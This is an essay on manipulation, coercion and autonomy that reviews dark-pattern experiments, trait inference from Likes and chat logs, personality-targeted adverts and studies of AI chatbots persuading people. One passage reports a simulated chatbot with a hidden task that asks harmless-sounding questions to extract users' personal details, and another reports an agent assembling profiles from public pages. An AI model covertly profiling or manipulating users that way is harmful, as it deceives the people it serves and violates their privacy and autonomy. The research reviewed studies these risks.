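Since pressure comes in degrees, several philosophers have put persuasion, manipulation and coercion on a single scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation traces the idea to Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote about medical consent in 1986. They imagine a patient who isn't convinced she needs a drug. Her physician makes clear he will be upset if she doesn't take it, and she gives in because she is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with him. She could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Faden and her colleagues place cases like this between persuasion and coercion, and call them manipulation.

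Joel Feinberg's longer spectrum runs from outright compulsion, through coercion, coercive pressure, manipulation, persuasion and enticement, to simple requests. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver suggest that coercion begins on such a scale when incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

The scale suits nagging and guilt trips, which put open pressure on people in varying degrees, but it does not suit trickery. Ines feels no pressure when a message reaches her on a Sunday night, and a company would come no closer to coercing her by hiding its methods better. Joseph Raz's distinction explains why more manipulation does not become coercion. Coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

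An influence can be hard to resist without being coercive. A doctor who shows a patient solid evidence that she will die without a drug leaves her very little to deliberate about, but he has persuaded her. The danger of refusing comes from the illness, and he only reports it. He would be coercing her if he threatened to impose a penalty of his own for refusing.

One way to improve the single scale of pressure is to add a second dimension for trickery, running from honest argument to outright lies. Sapir Handelman has suggested something similar, with a third dimension for control. The reasoned offer to Ines is then low on both pressure and trickery, and the open threat to delete her files is high only on pressure. An invented deadline ("free accounts close tonight", when they do not) is high on both. The Sunday-night message is harder to place because it need not contain a lie, so the second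 dimension must also cover other ways of interfering with a person's judgement. The two dimensions also don't explain why people use the word "manipulation" for both moderate pressure and trickery, but they still sort cases clearly better than the single scale.

### Experiments on dark patterns

Some dark patterns rely mainly on pressure and others on trickery. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested both kinds in randomised experiments on large samples of American adults. Strahilevitz (2022) described the designs and results in a presentation of the same name for California's privacy regulator.

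In the first experiment, participants spent about ten minutes answering questions about themselves and their attitudes to privacy. They then read on a screen that an algorithm had identified them as unusually concerned about privacy, and that the researchers had signed them up for a data protection plan, which would cost them a monthly fee after a free trial. They believed their own money was at stake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, but the researchers charged nobody and explained the deception at the end.

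The control group could simply accept or decline. The "mild" group saw "Accept and continue (recommended)", already ticked, beside "Other options". Anyone who chose "Other options" could refuse only by selecting "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history". The "aggressive" group saw the same two screens. Those who refused then had to get through up to three screens of text with ten-second countdowns, and then a final prompt on which "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

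| | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Felt free to refuse (7 = perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

*A Juridicidade e a Regulamentação dos Dark Patterns* (2023), a Portuguese-language study of how the law treats these designs, reports that 65 people in the aggressive group quit rather than click through, compared with nine in the mild group and none in the control group. Those who quit gave up their payment for work they had mostly finished. They also never reached the question about freedom to refuse, so the score of 4.7 probably understates how much pressure the aggressive design exerted.

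Even so, it is hard to call the aggressive design coercive. Refusing took patience and careful reading, but it is reasonable to expect people to sit through three short countdowns to avoid a monthly bill. Acceptance almost quadrupled under pressure that falls well short of Kligman and Culver's threshold. Companies therefore have little commercial need to coerce anyone, and a law that prohibited only coercion would not cover the designs in this experiment.

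The second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested individual techniques. After making their choice, about half the participants had to answer a double negative: "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" Of these, 33.4 per cent answered yes and so accepted the plan, but only half of those who accepted knew that they had. The rest misread the question, and nobody had pressured them. Small print that hid the price, and a false claim that only three memberships were left, put people in a better mood than the plain offer did. A regulator that relied on complaints would learn about countdowns long before it learned about small print.

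Price had surprisingly little effect on acceptance. At $8.99 a month, 19.8 per cent accepted, compared with 17.3 per cent at $38.99, and the difference was not statistically significant. The free first month may explain part of this, as nearly three quarters said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it. Strahilevitz thinks far fewer would have cancelled.

Education mattered more. Dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2 to 17.8 per cent among people with no more than a high school diploma, and from 17.8 to 22 per cent among those with a degree. Without dark patterns, the less educated group was more reluctant to buy, and the designs removed most of that difference.

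Sceptics of regulation reply that motivated consumers can and will protect themselves. *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, by Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, examines this argument. People can't protect themselves against a trick they don't notice, however motivated they are. *Dark Patterns in Online Shopping* (2021) reports a separate experiment with a mock web shop, in which a double negative raised newsletter sign-ups by 12 per cent although 60 per cent of participants recognised the manipulation. More than 11 per cent bought an extra product by accident. The results agree with Luguri and Strahilevitz's on trickery, but the experiment did not repeat their test of escalating pressure.

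*SusBench* (2025) inserted dark patterns into shopping tasks for 29 people, who learned the study's real purpose only afterwards. The group was too small and too young, with a median age of 25, to give reliable rates for the general public. The researchers also checked that none of their designs used extreme shaming language, to avoid psychological harm. If other laboratories take the same care, their experiments will tend to leave out the harshest tactics a company might use.

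### Can a hidden influence coerce?

On Nozick's account, a threat works by giving its target a reason to comply. Ines pays because she believes she will lose the photographs if she refuses. If she doesn't know about that consequence, it can't be part of her reason for paying, so the second, fourth and sixth conditions all fail. An influence wholly hidden from her therefore cannot coerce her in this sense, however strongly it affects her. This conflicts with the common habit of calling algorithmic influence coercive because it is secret.

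The company can hide much else about a threat. It may not reveal that it is bluffing. Its software may also have inferred that Ines keeps no backup, and the staff may send the midnight deadline only to customers like her. The coercion is still visible to her because she knows about the threat, but she doesn't know that the company used profiling to choose whom to threaten.

The difference affects what would help Ines. If she learned that the Sunday-night message was timed to her mood, she could discount it or wait until Monday. But she already understands the midnight deadline, and learning how the company selected her would not get her photographs back.

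There is a serious argument for also using the word "coercion" when nobody makes a threat. Suppose the company's software hides the download button from customers it expects to leave, and Ines concludes that her files cannot be moved. She is as stuck as if someone had threatened her, and less able to protest because she does not know anything is wrong. It would be strange if the company could avoid the charge of coercion by removing her way out so thoroughly that it never needed to threaten her.

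*The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) gives this argument some theoretical support. Anderson objects that philosophers since Nozick have concentrated on pressure on the victim's will and neglected the coercer's power. On his view, coercion is the use of a power to enforce decisions about what others will do, typically through force, violence or the threat of either. It can include direct constraint and need not change any particular choice. The criminal law, for example, coerces people even where nobody can identify an act it prevented.

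The hidden button fits this view fairly well because it disables something Ines could otherwise do. The philosophical literature also has another name for it, situational manipulation. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, distinguishes this, which changes a person's circumstances, from psychological manipulation, which changes their state of mind. In his example, from Joel Rudinow, a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit a man. He climbs a water tower and makes such a scene that the police bring him back, and the admitting officer has to take him. Some theorists therefore describe covertly restricting a person's alternatives as manipulation. Raz's contrast counts against calling the hidden button manipulation, since the company has interfered with Ines's options. If manipulation by definition leaves a person's options in place, the hidden button should be classed with force, and it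 is coercive when the remaining options are unacceptable.

None of this applies to the Sunday-night message or to a feed that ranks posts by predicted response. Both steer people without disabling anything, and a definition of coercion broad enough to include them would also include most advertising.

Another way to widen the definition of coercion is to include pressure from unpleasant feelings. Kiener mentions researchers in El Paso who put mirrors in supermarket trolleys so that shoppers would think about their weight. Caloia has argued that the shame this causes may be severe enough to be coercive. That may be true for some people, but in Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment, making people say that they did not care about protecting their data had no significant effect on their mood, so neither website designers nor their critics should assume that every shaming phrase causes serious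 distress.

### From a reminder to a threat

Ines's case can now change one step at a time.

1. **The company reminds her every day.** Each reminder has a "no thanks" button that works. This is nagging, and refusing costs her a few seconds.
2. **The price rises from $3 to $6 a month if she hesitates.** Like Frankfurt's merchant, the company has made a poorer offer, unless it had promised her the lower price.
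3. **The company slows down free accounts until she pays.** If it had promised normal speed, this is a threat by Wertheimer's first test. It fails the second because she can put up with the delay or take her files elsewhere.
4. **Free storage ends in 60 days.** She can download everything with one click. She loses something useful, but she has an acceptable way to refuse.
5. **Free storage ends in 60 days, and the company lets her download only ten files at a time.** She has 40,000 photographs, so leaving would take 4,000 downloads. The company now controls both the deadline and the exit.
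6. **She pays by midnight or the company deletes the only copies.** The company threatens something it has no right to do, and she has no reasonable alternative. This is coercion on almost any account.

The fifth step is an example of lock-in, where leaving a service is so hard that customers stay with it on bad terms. David Zimmerman illustrates what is wrong with this using the case of a destitute man on an island who accepts work for a pittance. If the employer merely found him there, the offer is not coercive, though it may be exploitative. If the employer has been preventing anyone from building boats, Zimmerman considers the offer coercive, because it should be compared with the situation the man would be in without that interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the coercion lies more in the ban on boats than in the offer of work. Similarly, the ten-file limit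 does more to coerce Ines than the subscription price does. If moving 40,000 files were difficult for purely technical reasons, she would be just as stuck, but the company would not have coerced her.

A small change to the sixth step removes the coercion. If Ines has copies of everything on a drive in her desk, the company makes the same threat, but she has a good alternative and can let the deadline pass. By Lamond's distinction, the company behaves coercively but does not coerce her. Whether a message coerces someone can therefore depend on a fact that isn't in the message but that profiling software might be able to guess.

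Obstructed cancellation works the same way on a smaller scale. A cancellation page five menus deep makes leaving tedious, but most people can still find it. If the last menu has no way to cancel and the company keeps charging her card, Ines faces something more like force than pressure, because she cannot stop the payments through the service.

Other services are difficult to give up because people depend on them. "Let us profile you or lose your account" matters little to someone who uses the account for games, but it is a serious threat to someone whose clients can reach her only there. Joan McGregor's theory of coercion is based on bargaining power instead of a baseline. The stronger party coerces the weaker if the weaker one depends on it, it has influence over whether she suffers some significant harm, and it takes advantage of this. On McGregor's view, the demand could coerce the second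 user even if the company did nothing to create her dependence. Zimmerman would call that exploitation. McGregor seems right that power matters, but her conditions may also cover much ordinary business, since many suppliers sell things their customers cannot do without.

### Compulsion

Someone who can't stop scrolling is closer to being compelled than coerced, though she might say that the app forces her to. In compulsion, a person's own desire moves her whether or not she thinks it reasonable to act on it. Frankfurt built compulsion into his definition of coercion, on which a coercive threat arouses an irresistible desire to avoid the penalty. He wanted to explain why people are not morally responsible for what they do under coercion. Few others have followed him. A woman who calmly judges that her wallet isn't worth dying for and hands it to a robber has not lost control of her desires,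 but the robber has still coerced her.

Compulsion also doesn't require a second party. If Ines checks forty times a night that her photographs are still there, she may be acting compulsively even though nobody has demanded anything. An acceptable way out would help a coerced customer, but a compulsive user already has one and doesn't take it. If the company identified such users and sent them more notifications, it would be exploiting how they decide, which is manipulation. This would become coercion only if the company also threatened them or closed the way out.

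Suppose a user cannot get through an evening without her companion chatbot, and its operator tells her that she must upgrade or lose the bot's memory of their conversations. By Wertheimer's tests, this is a threat only if she had some right to the memory, however distressed she is. Feinberg's theory measures coercion by how frightening and unwelcome the alternative is to the particular person, so she can count as coerced even if other customers would not care. It also implies that the threat of a pat on the back can coerce someone with a dire fear of being patted. That sounds absurd as a general rule, but less so if the person making the threat chose it because of the fear.

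## What can systems infer about people, and how does that weaken autonomy?

A storage company might want to send its midnight deadline only to customers without backups, or its reassuring offer only to those who feel low. It would first have to infer from customers' behaviour which of them fit. How seriously to take the charge of manipulation depends partly on how well software can do this, since a company cannot target a weakness it cannot detect.

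### From clicks to predictions

Software that learns to predict a trait needs examples of people whose trait is on record. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, got theirs from a Facebook application called myPersonality, through which volunteers took psychological tests and shared their profiles and their Likes. (A Like is a click that shows approval of something on Facebook, such as a band's page.) The researchers then worked as follows:

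1. They drew up a table with 58,466 users down the side and 55,814 Likes across the top. A cell contained 1 if the user had clicked that Like and 0 otherwise.
2. They compressed the table. People who like one thing often like certain others, so a technique called singular-value decomposition could replace the thousands of columns with 100 numbers per user, each summarising a pattern of Likes.
3. They fitted an equation to users whose trait they knew. For age it was: age = α + β₁C₁ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀. The Cs are a user's 100 numbers, and α and the βs are values chosen to bring the predictions as close as possible to the real ages. For yes-or-no traits, a similar equation produced a probability.
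4. They fitted the equation on nine tenths of the users, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had served as the test.

Anyone who has the fitted equation can apply it to people who never took a test. The equation can work even if nobody understands why. Liking "Curly Fries", for example, was among the best predictors of high intelligence, for no obvious reason. Fewer than 5 per cent of the users whom the researchers labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions relied mostly on weaker but more popular signs, such as liking Britney Spears. Users may therefore reveal a trait even if they avoid the pages obviously linked to it.

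The model's accuracy varied considerably by trait. Given one gay man and one heterosexual man, it gave the gay man the higher score 88 per cent of the time. It could tell Democrats from Republicans in 85 per cent of such pairs, and users whose parents had separated from other users in 60 per cent. Guessing would be right in 50 per cent. These figures measure how well the model compares two people, not the share of users it labels correctly. That share can be high even when the labels use no information about individuals. Only 4.3 per cent of the men in the sample counted as gay, so labelling every man heterosexual would be right almost 96 per cent of the time.

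For personality, the researchers measured the correlation between predictions and test scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Openness to experience, roughly a taste for novelty over convention, reached 0.43, close to the 0.50 correlation between two sittings of the same test. Extraversion reached 0.40, but satisfaction with life only 0.17. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that the low figure for satisfaction may be partly because people's answers shift with their mood, while their Likes build up over a longer period.

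Predicting a passing mood therefore takes different data. The software would need a record of how people felt at particular moments, perhaps from an app that asked them, and of what they did in the preceding hours. It would then make a new prediction every evening, whereas the Facebook model made one per person. A company could also do without predicting mood. If it records who subscribes after which message and at what hour, its software can learn that customers who behave as Ines does on Sunday nights respond to reassurance, even if nobody at the company knows they are sad.

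### Inference from ordinary text

Language models made it possible to infer traits without collecting examples first. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer the writers' age, sex, location, income and four other attributes. In one illustration, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. The models' first answers were right up to 85 per cent of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. Anonymising software did not prevent these inferences, because it left slang and turns of phrase in place.

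The researchers checked these answers against their own labels, which they had spent about 112 hours producing by reading the profiles. The test therefore covers only what a patient human reader could find. Few people have had to worry about a stranger spending hours reading their old comments, but the fall in cost changes that.

Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot with a task hidden from its user. While making pleasant conversation, it asked harmless-sounding questions whose answers would reveal personal details. A company that runs a chatbot could use this method to find out where Ines lives without waiting for her to mention it.

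*Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, a 2025 paper on the privacy risks of language models, describes a craze that April for uploading photographs of dimly lit bars and street corners to ChatGPT, which often identified the place correctly. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts with little more than a name and an employer or university and searches public pages for the rest. It assembled profiles with over 90 per cent factual accuracy in under ten minutes each, for less than $3. They also explain how harmless details can together identify someone. A student posts an acceptance email for her first academic paper with her name blacked out, and elsewhere mentions the food near her campus. The region displayed on her post identifies the university, and the conference's public list of papers then supplies her name.

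The most revealing type of record depends on the trait. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) compares how well the ChatGPT, Google and YouTube histories of 212 people in India predict personal traits, on a 0-to-1 score that penalises both false alarms and misses. ChatGPT logs gave the best predictions of education (0.78), age (0.54) and voting preference (0.52). Google searches were better for predicting gender (0.90), and YouTube searches were better for predicting religion (0.83). A company with access to several of these histories could use whichever best predicts each trait.

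Personality has proved harder to read from conversation. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three language models transcripts of interviews with American adults about recent emotional and social experiences. They then compared the models' personality ratings with the speakers' own answers to a ten-question personality test. No correlation exceeded 0.27. The models gave similar ratings when the researchers ran them again, and this consistency could make them seem more accurate than they were. Such a short test is a rough measure, and newer models may do better, but the results count against the common claim that software knows people better than they know themselves.

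Evidence on mental states is thinner. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's first answer about mental health attributes was right 74.6 per cent of the time. But the 240 conversations were synthetic and about mental health, so much of the relevant information was easy to infer. Even in these conversations, the model's first answer about how often a person got social or emotional support was right only 39.6 per cent of the time. Inferring from Ines's typing that she is low on a particular Sunday is much harder.

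Other people's software can also reveal private facts about Ines. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistants that answer routine messages on a user's behalf. An assistant booking a hotel for someone with diabetes might ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies without naming the condition. The researchers told the assistants to protect privacy, then had a second model read the replies and guess what the user would want to keep private. Three of the five assistants almost never stated the sensitive fact. But in 16 to 25 per cent of cases, after an adjustment for lucky guesses, it was among the second model's top three guesses for at least one of five replies. The storage company could learn something about Ines this way without trying to profile her.

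### A detector that is usually wrong

An inference can be worth acting on even if it is wrong about most of the people it flags. In an invented example, the storage company has one million users, of whom 5 per cent are in a low mood on a given Sunday. Its software correctly flags 70 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other users.

| | In a low mood | Not in a low mood | Total |
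|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35,000 | 95,000 | 130,000 |
| Not flagged | 15,000 | 855,000 | 870,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 130,000 flagged users, 35,000, or 27 per cent, are in a low mood. Most flags are wrong because users who are not in a low mood far outnumber those who are. Yet low mood is over five times as common among flagged users as in the whole population.

Suppose the reassuring message sells a subscription to 4 per cent of people in a low mood and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would sell about 1,500 subscriptions if sent to 130,000 users picked at random, and 2,350 if sent to the 130,000 flagged users, including 1,400 to people in a low mood. The company would get over 50 per cent more sales from the same number of messages.

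The company could also make the software stricter. If the software then detected only 30 per cent of low users but wrongly flagged just 1 per cent of the others, it would flag 24,500 people, 61 per cent of them low. The company would reach fewer low users, but they would make up a larger share of the people it reached. A business that pays for each message might prefer this, while one that owns the app may not care how many messages it wastes.

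"Our predictions are mostly wrong" is therefore a poor defence against a charge of exploiting low moods, because the company can exploit them without knowing how Ines feels. A misplaced message about feeling in control does its recipient little harm, but other errors can be dangerous. Kosinski and colleagues discuss an American retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them offers. They warn that such vouchers could reveal a pregnancy to a woman's family, or wrongly suggest one, in a place where an unmarried mother would be in danger.

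### Do adverts matched to personality work?

Inferring a trait helps an advertiser only if people with that trait respond differently. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested this in three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. ("Persuasion" in the title covers any influence on behaviour.) Facebook let advertisers select users by Likes but not by personality. The researchers used the myPersonality data to find Likes typical of introverts, such as "Computers", and of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh".

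The first campaign, for a beauty retailer, showed adverts designed for introverted or extraverted women to audiences of both kinds. The second, for a crossword app, did the same with people high or low in openness. The third promoted a puzzle game to people who liked similar games, an audience that turned out to be introverted. The company's usual advert included the line "Intense action and brain-bending puzzles!", while the tailored one began "Phew! Hard day?"

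| Result per 100,000 people reached | Matched advert | Mismatched or standard advert |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, purchases | 15 | 10 |
| Crossword app, installations | 661 | 507 |
| Puzzle game, installations | 374 | 324 |

Matching raised purchases from the beauty retailer by about half but had no effect on clicks. In the crossword campaign, most of the effect came from people low in openness. Matz and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because they judged each person's personality from a single Like, whereas a platform could use that person's whole history.

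Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, object that the design cannot establish what caused the difference. The study's researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's software chose which members of each audience saw an advert. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that a platform delivers each advert to a mix of users optimised for that advert, so two adverts in the same test can reach different sorts of people. If the software had shown the lively beauty advert mainly to students and the quiet one mainly to wealthier women, the sales figures might reflect income more than personality.

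Matz and colleagues agreed that delivery software can distort field studies in general, but argued in *Reply to Eckles et al* that it was highly unlikely to explain their results. Their finding that each beauty advert sold more to the audience it was designed for gives them some support. If Facebook had just found better customers for one advert, that advert should have sold more to both audiences. But the software could have selected differently for each combination of advert and audience. Only an experiment that randomly assigns individuals to adverts, and ensures they see them, would resolve the question.

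Researchers who control what each participant sees avoid this difficulty. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed people real political adverts from Facebook in three experiments, and participants rated those that matched their openness as more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* describes a study in which AI wrote the adverts. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher in extraversion, a typical difference between people, were willing to pay $33 more for an iPhone advertised in an extraverted style. These experiments are better controlled than the Facebook campaigns, but they measured survey answers rather than the purchases that the campaigns tracked.

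Carrella and colleagues also knew their participants' openness from a questionnaire, while an advertiser usually has to infer it. By a rough calculation, if an inferred score correlates at 0.40 with real extraversion, as scores based on Facebook Likes did, a one-standard-deviation difference in it would be worth about $13 of the $33. At the correlations Zhu and colleagues found, it would be worth less than $9. Matching to personality probably works, but experiments that use people's true scores overstate what an advertiser could gain by inferring them.

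### What autonomy requires

An influence can succeed without weakening anyone's autonomy, as a good argument does. Whether targeted influence weakens it depends on what autonomy is.

In procedural theories, whether a decision is autonomous depends on how the person reached it, not on what she decided. Susser and colleagues adopt a version with two conditions. Under the competency condition, a person must be able to think through her options, form an intention and act on it. Under the authenticity condition, she must be able to endorse the values and desires behind the decision as her own. She doesn't have to examine her motives for every purchase, as long as she could. The philosopher John Christman, whose work they draw on, adds that a desire is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after learning how she came to have it.

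According to relational theories, autonomy also depends on other people. In the milder versions, people need upbringing and company to learn to make decisions, and a society that offers options worth choosing between. Susser and colleagues accept the milder view. In stronger versions, such as Marina Oshana's, someone under another person's control is not autonomous even if she approves of every choice she makes, because she does not have the final say over her own life.

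The Sunday-night message does badly on the procedural tests. The company picks the hour when Ines is least able to think the offer through, which reduces her competency. The added line gives her a motive, the wish to have one thing under control, without letting her see why it feels so pressing just then. If she learned how the company had produced that motive, she might well disown it. On the stronger relational theories, one could also object that the company's private knowledge of Ines gives it power over her before it sends anything. This objection seems exaggerated for a storage company she could leave tomorrow, but it is more plausible for a service she depends on for work or friendship.

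The procedural argument relies on people routinely discounting what they hear. A diner who knows that the waiter earns commission on wine takes his recommendation less seriously, though she can still order the bottle. Susser and colleagues, following Joseph Raz, say that people can usually understand the influences on them and allow for them when deciding, which is why they don't feel constantly manipulated. But people can only allow for influences they know about. Ines knows that the company wants to sell her something and probably discounts the offer for that. She can't also allow for the timing, because she doesn't know that it was connected to her mood. She may even take her sudden interest in the offer as a sign that she needs it.

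Carrella and colleagues tested whether people discount a message once they know about the targeting. Some of the matched adverts in their experiments came with a pop-up warning, which in later versions said that the advert seemed to be in a style tailored to appeal to the reader, probably because of psychological microtargeting. The warnings made no meaningful difference, although the experiments were large enough to detect a 5 per cent drop in persuasiveness. Matched adverts were still more persuasive even when participants had been warned.

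This weakens the case for disclosure as a solution. It does less damage to the argument about autonomy, which is that people should have the chance to discount a message, whether or not they take it. The warning also gave them little reason to discount the message. An advert can be in a style someone likes and still be accurate, so a reader might consider the warning and sensibly keep her opinion. A warning such as "You are seeing this because you seem unhappy tonight" would be different, because it would give Ines reason to think that her own judgement, as well as the advert, might be less reliable than usual.

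### A cafeteria that rearranges itself

Fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a fixed nudge. Every customer sees the same arrangement, and the manager expects it to work on only some of them. Susser has asked what would happen if the cafeteria were arranged differently for each person. No manager could do that with real shelves, but a website can, which is the idea behind Yeung's hypernudges. In her account, the arrangement also keeps changing in response to what the person does, as Faraoni (2023) explains in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*.

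Adjusting to people's responses can matter more than profiling them beforehand. In an invented example, 300 customers would respond only to reassurance, 300 only to a discount and 300 only to a deadline. A company that sends everyone the same message persuades 300 of them. A company that knows nothing about any of them, but switches to another message after each refusal, could persuade all 900 by the third attempt. Real customers would be harder to persuade, and some would leave in annoyance after the second message.

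Faraoni says that an AI system can build an "extremely accurate cognitive profile" of a single user. The weak results on personality make this doubtful, but a system that learns by trial and error can work with a poor profile. When a user ignores a message, the system can replace a wrong inference about them with a better one.

Continuous adjustment also makes an influence harder to learn about. A regular customer can notice that the fruit is always at eye level and start reaching past it. She can mention it to a friend, who will see the same thing, and a journalist or an inspector can photograph the counter. But if Ines learns to ignore offers on Sunday nights, the software may start sending them on Tuesday mornings. Her friend's screen looks different, so they learn little by comparing notes. Even the company's staff may not know which version she saw or why the software chose it, unless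 they kept a record.

A language course that gives a learner harder exercises as she improves also adjusts continuously, and it leaves her more capable than before. The effect on the person depends on the result the system adjusts towards. The course counts correct answers, which the learner wants, while the storage company counts subscriptions, which may or may not be good for Ines.

### Objections to the autonomy argument

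Parents, friends, teachers and advertisements shape everyone's preferences, and nobody chooses a first language or a childhood religion after weighing the alternatives. If such influence destroyed autonomy, nobody would have any, so a critic may ask what is special about software. Susser and colleagues reply that autonomy requires people to be able to reflect on their preferences and endorse or reject them, even if others shaped those preferences.

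The reply works, but it concedes that being hidden cannot be the whole problem. Much of what a family does to a child is as hidden from the child as the storage company's timing is from Ines, and most people never find out where their tastes came from. But a decent upbringing also teaches the child to question things, eventually including her parents. The Sunday-night message teaches Ines nothing of that kind and depends on her not questioning it. Christman's test separates the two cases fairly well, since many people learn how their parents influenced them and are glad of it. An upbringing designed to prevent questions rightly does less well on the test.

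Another objection is that the effects, such as five extra purchases per 100,000 women, are too small to threaten anyone's autonomy. Carrella and colleagues mention studies that found only small effects from targeted political messages, or effects only in particular groups. They also cite a review of over 700 experiments that found an average correlation of about 0.20 between tailoring a message and how people responded, which corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variation in responses.

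These figures are a good reason to disbelieve claims that profiling can change a whole population's behavior at will, but they don't show that the effect on each person is small. An average of five in 100,000 could mean that matching caused five women to buy and had no effect on the rest. The average also doesn't show who those five were, which would matter if most were lonely or in debt.

Companies will keep targeting adverts by personality even if few people respond, because it can nearly halve the advertising cost of each sale. In the beauty campaign, each sale from the extraverted advert cost £8.32 in advertising when the audience's personality matched the advert and £15.93 when it did not. Still, if only a few people are affected and they lose only the price of some make-up, the total harm is modest. There is more reason for concern when a single decision can be costly, such as taking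 out a loan. Matz and colleagues give the example of casino adverts aimed at people whose traits are associated with problem gambling.

The hardest objection to the view that hidden influence weakens autonomy is that it sometimes helps people do what they already want to do. Matz and colleagues suggest that software could identify highly neurotic people who show early signs of depression and direct them to professional advice. If one of them wanted help but didn't know where to look, it seems perverse to complain that the advice arrived at the right moment.

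Susser and colleagues would still see a harm in this, though perhaps one worth accepting, because hidden help makes it harder for people to understand themselves. They imagine someone who has struggled with a bad habit all his life and one day finds it gone. They say he would be happy, but perhaps also confused and suspicious. He might be, but plenty of people would just be happy, and those who were uneasy might stop worrying once they heard the explanation.

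Whether the person asked for help matters. Suppose Ines installs an app to stop smoking and agrees that it may predict her cravings and choose when to send encouragement. She will not know why a message arrives at 9.40, but she knows that the app times its messages using these predictions, and she can switch it off. This is like asking a friend to hide the cigarettes. Not knowing the details is part of a plan she made herself, so the app supports her autonomy even though she cannot see some of its influence.

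Nobody asked for the messages about depression, so that case falls between the smoking app and the Sunday-night offer. An organisation could bring it closer to the app by telling people why they were seeing the advice and letting them turn it off. Most recipients might not be depressed, as in the low-mood example, but an unnecessary leaflet would do most of them little harm. By being open, such a service would probably lose a few readers who disliked having software assess their mood. The storage company would have more to lose by telling Ines why her offer came on a Sunday.

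## How far can AI conversation change beliefs and choices, and by what means?

Ines can argue with a chatbot, which she cannot do with an advert. Tens of thousands of people have had conversations like this in experiments, mostly about politics, while researchers measured what changed. The researchers generally use "persuasion" in the wide sense, to mean any movement towards the position the model was told to promote.

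### Nine minutes of political argument

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after talking with one of 19 language models instructed to move them towards a particular position. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in average final ratings between this group and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

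On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points, or by 15.2 among people who had started out disagreeing. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had 41 per cent more effect than a 200-word message it wrote, and with the later GPT-4.5 the gap was 52 per cent. When the researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again a month after their one short conversation, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

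An average shift of 9.4 points could come from everyone moving a little or from a tenth of the participants moving almost the whole length of the scale, so it does not mean that 9.4 per cent of people changed sides.

These participants were also paid. They had to exchange only two messages to earn their fee and averaged seven, over about nine minutes, so the conversations evidently held their interest. But the fee got them to start, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt how many people would choose to have a demanding political discussion with an AI in ordinary life. This is a good reason not to apply the 9.4 points to an election. The doubt applies less to people who already talk to a chatbot every evening without being paid, and an experiment with one conversation cannot show how a year of them would affect those people.

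Humans may be no better than AI models at persuading people in conversation. In the four experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), each participant exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI without being told which, and the AI was more persuasive. The human persuaders could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply, so some of the AI's advantage may have come from speed, which would also help it in real chats.

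The opinions people report on a slider are easy to change, so whether they act is a better test of persuasion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested this by having models promote a petition or the organisation behind it, while a control group chatted with a model about something unrelated. The models did persuade people to act. Both groups had talked to an AI, so a pleasant chat with one cannot by itself explain the effect.

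### Size, training, facts and personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues varied several features of the models separately, which makes it possible to compare their contributions.

| What the researchers changed or compared | Difference in effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | +1.59 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |
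| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | +2.32 |
| The same, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | +2.29 |
| Giving the model personal data | +0.43 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same further training. Among commercial models, which their makers had trained differently, size made no reliable difference. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both thought to be considerably larger. It was also more persuasive than the older GPT-4o, thought to be the same size. The changes OpenAI made after initial training therefore apparently mattered more than making a model ten times larger would have.

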